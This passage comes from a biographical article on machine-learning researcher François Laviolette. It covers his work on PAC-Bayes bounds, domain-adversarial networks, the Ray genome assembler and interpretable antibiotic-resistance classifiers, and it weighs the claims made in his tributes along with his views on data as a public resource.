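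More recent work tries to avoid such intermediate quantities or to sharpen them. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) converts a bound on the Gibbs risk into one for a fixed classifier, such as a majority vote, using two further quantities that also come with guarantees. In *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) draw one set of voting weights at random from a learned distribution and certify that particular vote. They report much better guarantees than those from classical indirect bounds, among which they include the C-bound. Germain, now at Laval, is a co-author, so part of the effort to replace the C-bound comes from the group that developed it.

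### Domain-adversarial networks

Laviolette's most cited paper is about domain adaptation, where new cases come from a different distribution than the training examples. The bounds above assume that the two distributions are the same, but often they aren't. A company may have labelled film reviews and want to classify book reviews, or have labelled synthetic images and need to recognise real ones. The labelled data are called the source and the unlabelled data the target.

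*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) builds on a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. Apart from terms that shrink as the samples grow, a classifier's risk on the target domain is at most the sum of its error on the source domain, a measure of how different the two domains look, and the lowest combined risk that any single available classifier achieves on both domains. One can estimate the difference between the domains by training another classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If that classifier's error rate is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it does no better than a coin toss.

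The network therefore has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, called features. A label predictor uses these features to predict the label, and a domain classifier uses them to predict which data set the input came from. Training should produce features that help predict the label but don't reveal the data set.

Gradient reversal does this in a single training process. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which passes a signal (the gradient) backwards through the network to determine how each part should change to reduce the error. The gradient reversal layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by a negative number, −λ, on the way back. The domain classifier keeps getting better at identifying the source, while the reversed gradient changes the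 feature extractor so that its features make this harder.

The method improved on the best earlier results for Amazon reviews and for image benchmarks, including handwritten digits and house numbers. It needs no labels for the target data, and programmers can add it to almost any standard network.

CAIAC calls this "his 2016 paper", after the year of journal publication, but it merged two projects, and Laviolette was the sixth of eight authors, four of them from Laval. In Moscow, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) had introduced the gradient reversal layer in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. A separate report by the Laval group that year supplied the detailed theoretical analysis and the experiments on reviews. The paper's nearly 5,000 citations show how widely the joint method spread, but are a poor measure of any one author's contribution.

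Other researchers soon used gradient reversal as a component. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) used it to replace a three-step training procedure with a single step, at the same level of performance. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, lists applications to object detection and reports the criticism that a single domain classifier matches the two data sets only as wholes. The features of handwritten 3s could end up aligned with those of printed 8s without the domain classifier detecting it. The third term of Ben-David's theorem allows for this failure, and gradient reversal does not reduce that term. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on speech synthesis, notes that an unusual example can send back so large a gradient that training becomes unstable. One remedy is to cap the gradient's size.

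## Genome research, the big-data centre and his public positions

Jacques Corbeil and his student went looking for a graph theorist in 2006 because sequencing machines read a genome as millions of short, overlapping fragments, which software called an assembler has to fit together. Corbeil told Université Laval that he had thought he was good at maths until he met Laviolette, and that over time each learned the other's language. He called their years of collaboration the most creative and productive of his career.

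### From DNA fragments to a graph

Many assemblers cut every fragment, or read, into overlapping words of a fixed length *k*. Each distinct word becomes a vertex of a de Bruijn graph. An arrow runs from one word to another if the second starts one letter after the first in some read. With *k* = 4, the read ATGGCG gives the path ATGG → TGGC → GGCG, and the read GGCGTA gives GGCG → GCGT → CGTA. Both reads contain GGCG, so their paths join into one that spells ATGGCGTA. The program stores each word only once, however many reads contain it, and doesn't need to compare the reads pair by pair.

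Boisvert, Laviolette and Corbeil (2010), in *Ray*, describe the ideal case, in which the reads have no errors and cover the whole genome, and no sequence longer than *k* letters occurs twice. The genome is then a walk that uses every arrow in the graph exactly once. Because DNA has two strands and the sequencing machines read both, the solution is actually two walks that divide the arrows between them. This is close to the decompositions in Laviolette's thesis, but in a finite graph.

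In real data, reading errors create dead ends and false detours in the graph, and repeated sequences cause worse problems. If the same long sequence occurs in two places in the genome, two paths enter it and two leave, and the graph doesn't show which exit belongs to which entrance. Only a read, or a pair of linked reads, that spans the whole repeat can show how they match.

Ray, the assembler the three men developed, therefore extends short paths one step at a time instead of looking for a walk through the whole graph. It starts from "seeds", which are unbranched paths made of words that occur too often to be reading errors. At a fork, it compares how many reads support each branch, giving more weight to reads that overlap most with the path so far. To be chosen, a branch needs more than three times the support of the other where reads are sparse, but only 1.3 times where they are plentiful.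 If neither branch has enough support, Ray stops, so it produces shorter pieces but makes fewer mistakes.

In a test on simulated, error-free reads from a bacterium, Ray produced 259 long pieces with no errors. A competing program, EULER-SR, produced 261, six of which were wrongly joined. Ray took nearly three and a half minutes, while ABySS, another competing program, took two.

Ray was new mainly because it could combine reads from different sequencing technologies in one run. Boisvert and colleagues wrote that mixing technologies systematically reduced both the number of pieces and the number of errors. Their results showed fewer pieces for all three bacteria they tested, but not consistently fewer errors. For *E. coli*, the mixed assembly had 234 wrong letters, compared with two using Illumina reads alone.

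### The human genome claim

CS-Can/Info-Can is roughly right that the algorithm could assemble a human genome in about ten hours. Its account is misleading where it says that the time fell from three weeks and that the algorithm could run on many processors at once, "a first at the time".

The test genomes in the 2010 paper were all bacterial, and a month after it appeared Sébastien Boisvert, who wrote the Ray software, was still unsure whether Ray could handle a human genome. He feared that the messages between processors would slow it down too much. His blog post *de novo assembly of Illumina CEO genome in 11.5 h* (2011) reported a run on 512 processor cores of Colosse, Laval's supercomputer, with 6.4 billion reads from the genome of Illumina's chief executive. Three months later, his poster at a faculty research day, *Assemblage de novo de génomes humains en quelques heures* (2011), reported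 five hours for the same data on the same number of cores. Ray's *Publications* lists no journal paper devoted to the human assembly.

According to the poster, three weeks was the time for ALLPATHS-LG, a program from the Broad Institute in Massachusetts. The claim therefore compares two different programs, and the poster doesn't specify the computer that ran the slower one. Other programs were already much faster than ALLPATHS-LG. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *SWAP-Assembler*, cite about 87 hours for ABySS and 21 hours for PASHA on another human genome. Ray's first run was roughly two to eight times as fast as those, not fifty times, but the comparison is imprecise because the data and machines differed.

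Ray was not the first parallel assembler to assemble a human genome. Boisvert and colleagues themselves wrote in 2010 that ABySS had already done so, and *ABySS 2.0* describes the original ABySS as the first software to assemble a human genome from short reads.

The result was also a rough draft. The March assembly had 1.8 million pieces totalling 1.77 billion letters, a little over half the length of the human genome, and the June assembly reached about three-quarters. Half the letters in the March assembly were in pieces of at least 1,341 letters, which was normal for short reads. Meng and colleagues' own assembler took only 26 minutes to assemble a human genome on 2,048 cores, but its pieces were hardly longer, at 1,368 letters by the same measure.

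Laviolette's own contribution to Ray is easier to identify than his contribution to the learning theory. In his doctoral thesis, *Assemblage adaptatif de génomes et de méta-génomes par passage de messages*, Boisvert (2014) lists the programming among his own contributions. He thanks Laviolette, his co-supervisor, for "combinatorial contributions" and for always being ready to discuss graphs and their links with biology.

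The group then extended Ray to samples that contain many species, such as gut bacteria. In *Ray Meta* (2012), Boisvert, Raymond and colleagues simulated a mixture of 1,000 bacterial genomes and assembled it in under 16 hours on 1,024 cores. They recovered about 80% of the total sequence, and 1.3% of the longer pieces contained serious errors.

### Readable rules for antibiotic resistance

Laviolette and Corbeil also worked with doctoral student Alexandre Drouin to predict from a bacterium's genome whether an antibiotic would work against it. They used the set covering machine, Marchand's method for building a classifier from a few simple rules. *Learning interpretable models of phenotypes from whole genome sequences* (2014) applied it to 390 strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and four antibiotics. *Large scale modeling of antimicrobial resistance with interpretable classifiers* (2016) was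 a step towards a much larger study and used the same supercomputer that had run Ray.

Three years later, Drouin, Letarte and colleagues (2019) published the large study, *Interpretable genotype-to-phenotype classifiers with performance guarantees*. They used genomes from a public database to make 107 data sets, each for one species and one antibiotic, covering 12 species and 56 antibiotics in all. They described each genome by the 31-letter DNA words it contains, much as Ray does with shorter words, and gave the program no information about known resistance genes. A data set might have a few hundred genomes and tens of millions of words, so a program could easily find words that fit the training data by chance.

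Each rule checks whether one word is present or absent. The set covering machine joins a few rules with "and" or with "or", and a second method arranges them in a decision tree. For example, one model predicts that tuberculosis bacteria will resist the drug kanamycin if they have a certain mutation in the *rrs* gene or lack the normal sequence next to the *eis* gene. Biologists already knew that changes in either place cause resistance. The program found 31 interchangeable words for the first rule, all overlapping at one position. Each word is 31 letters long, so exactly 31 words can cover a given letter, and the researchers could tell that the rule had detected a single-letter change.

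They trained the models on 80% of each data set, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten random splits. Every model was right more than 70% of the time, three-quarters of them more than 90%, and 45% more than 95%. The table compares the set covering machine on five data sets with sparse logistic regression, a standard method that is also designed to use few features. The average number of words in each model is in brackets.

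| Species and antibiotic | Set covering machine | Sparse logistic regression | Always guessing the commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M. tuberculosis*, isoniazid | 96.3% (4.5) | 96.2% (2,242) | 65.8% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, gentamicin | 95.0% (3.9) | 95.2% (7,607) | 57.1% |
| *P. aeruginosa*, levofloxacin | 93.9% (1.2) | 93.7% (88) | 58.8% |
| *A. baumannii*, imipenem | 84.9% (2.7) | 88.0% (3,981) | 64.4% |
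| *E. coli*, amoxicillin/clavulanic acid | 81.8% (4.6) | 79.2% (3,727) | 69.7% |

The two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy across 12 such data sets, so the rules' advantage is that people can read them. The comparison slightly favours the rules, because logistic regression ran out of memory on the full data and was run on a million preselected words instead.

The guarantees in the paper's title are sample-compression bounds. Unlike the bounds for MinCq, they were tight enough for choosing the settings. Choosing them this way took one round of training for each setting instead of the ten needed for cross-validation, and the resulting models were about as accurate and usually shorter. The bounds are still loose as guarantees. For a tuberculosis model that uses four rules drawn from four genomes and misclassifies 150 of 4,000 training genomes, the formula gives an upper limit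 of about 18% on the true error. Real models of this kind misclassified about 4% of the test genomes.

A readable rule may not identify a cause. One model for *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and the antibiotic meropenem has a rule with 1,497 interchangeable words, which cover two neighbouring genes. One of the genes causes resistance to meropenem. The other protects against bleomycin, a cancer drug. Bacteria usually carry both genes together, so the program could not determine which one caused the resistance. The researchers noticed this only because they could read the rule and look up the genes.

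The models also did poorly on bacteria with intermediate resistance, probably because laboratory measurements are too imprecise to label that group reliably. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that some rules may reflect how strains are related instead of how resistance works. Splitting the data at random may hide this problem, since close relatives can end up in both the training and test sets. A hospital would therefore need to test the models on its own patients' bacteria before relying on them.

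*Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review from outside the group, cites the study as an example of rule lists that predict resistance accurately from a few DNA words. It adds that such lists are still less common in genomics than other ways of explaining models, probably because they are hard to compute.

### The big-data centre and its offshoots

Laval's big-data centre, the CRDM, was meant to bring together disciplines across the university, as the genome work had done with medicine and computer science. Université Laval formally accredited it in June 2016, so the earlier date of 2015 may be when its members started working together. It began with about 40 researchers and 125 students, interns and research staff from five faculties, including forestry and administration. They worked on unstructured data, bioinformatics, and security and confidentiality. Laviolette, the founding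 director, said the centre had come "at just the right time" and predicted an enormous demand for people with these skills.

When he died, the centre had about 50 researchers according to Laval, or more than 60 according to CS-Can/Info-Can. Its members had re-elected him for a second term on 14 September. The year was probably 2020 or 2021, because IID's *François Laviolette re-elected for a second term as Director* mentions posts he held only in his last years. The centre is still active and called its members to a general meeting in May 2026. The agenda for the previous year's meeting included changes in the centre's leadership, but CRDM announcements don't name the current director.

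Laviolette also helped set up two larger bodies. One was OBVIA, an observatory on the effects of AI and digital technology on society, which dates from 2018. He sat on its expert committee. The other was the Institute Intelligence and Data (IID), which opened in January 2020 to bring together AI research in the Quebec City area. The CRDM was one of its four founding centres.

The tributes are good evidence that colleagues saw him as the leader of this expansion, but they can't show how much of it would have happened without him. According to Laval's tribute, the university had only about fifteen AI researchers ten years earlier, in three departmental teams. The growth since then looks large partly because the CRDM's membership includes people from other fields who use large data sets without studying AI. AI research was also growing at most universities. Christian Gagné, who called him the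 "great builder" of AI research at Laval, knew the work at first hand, but he later directed the IID, so he was also describing the origins of his own institute. Minutes, funding applications or the memories of people who had opposed Laviolette's plans would be better evidence of his influence.

### Insurance and aircraft

Two of Laviolette's later projects extended his interest in readable models to industry. According to Université Laval's *Chaire de recherche industrielle CRSNG — Intact Corporation financière*, his insurance chair began on 1 May 2018. Its aims were to develop new rule-based models, find a basis for interpreting neural networks, and learn how to transform data to make the data easier to interpret. The research programme received nearly $6.5 million over five years from Intact, the federal research council and the university.

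Intact also had commercial reasons to pay for this, because Canadian insurers faced new online competitors and wanted to automate their operations. In Education News Canada's *Université Laval and Intact Financial Corporation team up to study big data* (2019), Laviolette said the chair would help the company gain "a more granular understanding of customer needs". A model that people can read may help a customer challenge a price, but it can also help an insurer set prices more finely, and the chair's stated aims don't cover how to balance the two.

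The other project was DEEL, short for "dependable and explainable learning", and Laviolette was its head scientist for Quebec. Its researchers worked with companies such as Thales, Bell, Bombardier and CAE to establish what would make AI certifiable in critical systems such as aircraft. Engineers normally certify software by checking it against written requirements, which is difficult with a neural network because nobody wrote its rules.

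### Explanations, risks and data

Laviolette seems to have wanted readable models first for scientific reasons and later for ethical ones. The 2014 paper on *Pseudomonas* gives the discovery of resistance mechanisms and drug targets as a reason for learning such models. The description of the insurance chair also presents his work in biology as a way to reveal new knowledge, but adds that people are more likely to accept critical decisions by algorithms if they can understand them. In the posthumous tributes, the argument was about responsibility. CS-Can/Info-Can writes that nobody can expect a machine to make critical decisions in health or insurance without a justification that humans can understand. This is probably a fair summary of his view, though not in his own words.

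Lyse Langlois, an ethicist who directed both OBVIA and Laval's Institute of Applied Ethics, gave Université Laval a similar account of how his thinking changed. She recalled that at first he saw mostly the benefits of AI, and that his curiosity and openness led him to consider the risks. He gradually developed his idea of a transparent, responsible and socially acceptable AI. He was the first researcher from the science and engineering faculty to take part in the ethics institute's activities, and he persuaded others to join. Langlois's account is stronger evidence than a general tribute because she worked with him on these questions, but she doesn't say when his thinking changed or which risks concerned him.

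CS-Can/Info-Can also says he took part in developing the Montréal Declaration, whose signatories commit to the responsible use of AI. This is the only source found for his involvement, and it isn't clear whether he drafted text, advised or attended consultations.

In a November 2021 speech quoted by Université Laval, Laviolette said in French that "data are a natural resource" and that "we are at a crossroads." He thought that all of Quebec society might sign a social contract on data within the next few years. He said he had been trying to spread this idea for five years, and had tried harder since learning that he had cancer.

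IVADO adds that he believed this resource belonged to citizens, and that the contract would also involve researchers, companies, non-profit organisations and decision-makers. CS-Can/Info-Can suggests it might start "a new Quiet Revolution". The original Quiet Revolution was the period in the 1960s when Quebec's government took over much of education and health care from the Catholic Church and nationalised most private electricity companies.

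The comparison with natural resources is clear about ownership, in that the public should share in the benefits of data as it does with hydroelectric power. It is less helpful on privacy, because medical data can reveal personal information and natural resources can't. The tributes don't record what terms Laviolette had in mind, such as who would consent to the use of data or who could refuse. He believed that researchers needed access to health data, so after his diagnosis he served on several health-data projects as both an AI expert and a patient, including a committee led by Quebec's chief scientist.

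He hoped the scholarship fund in his name would carry on this campaign, and called it the flagship "that will be able to replace me". It supports graduate students, particularly those working on interpretable models and the responsible use of data. By January 2022 it had raised just over $120,000. No later total has turned up. The CRDM's 2025 and 2026 meetings had scholarship programmes on their agendas, but the announcements don't name the fund.
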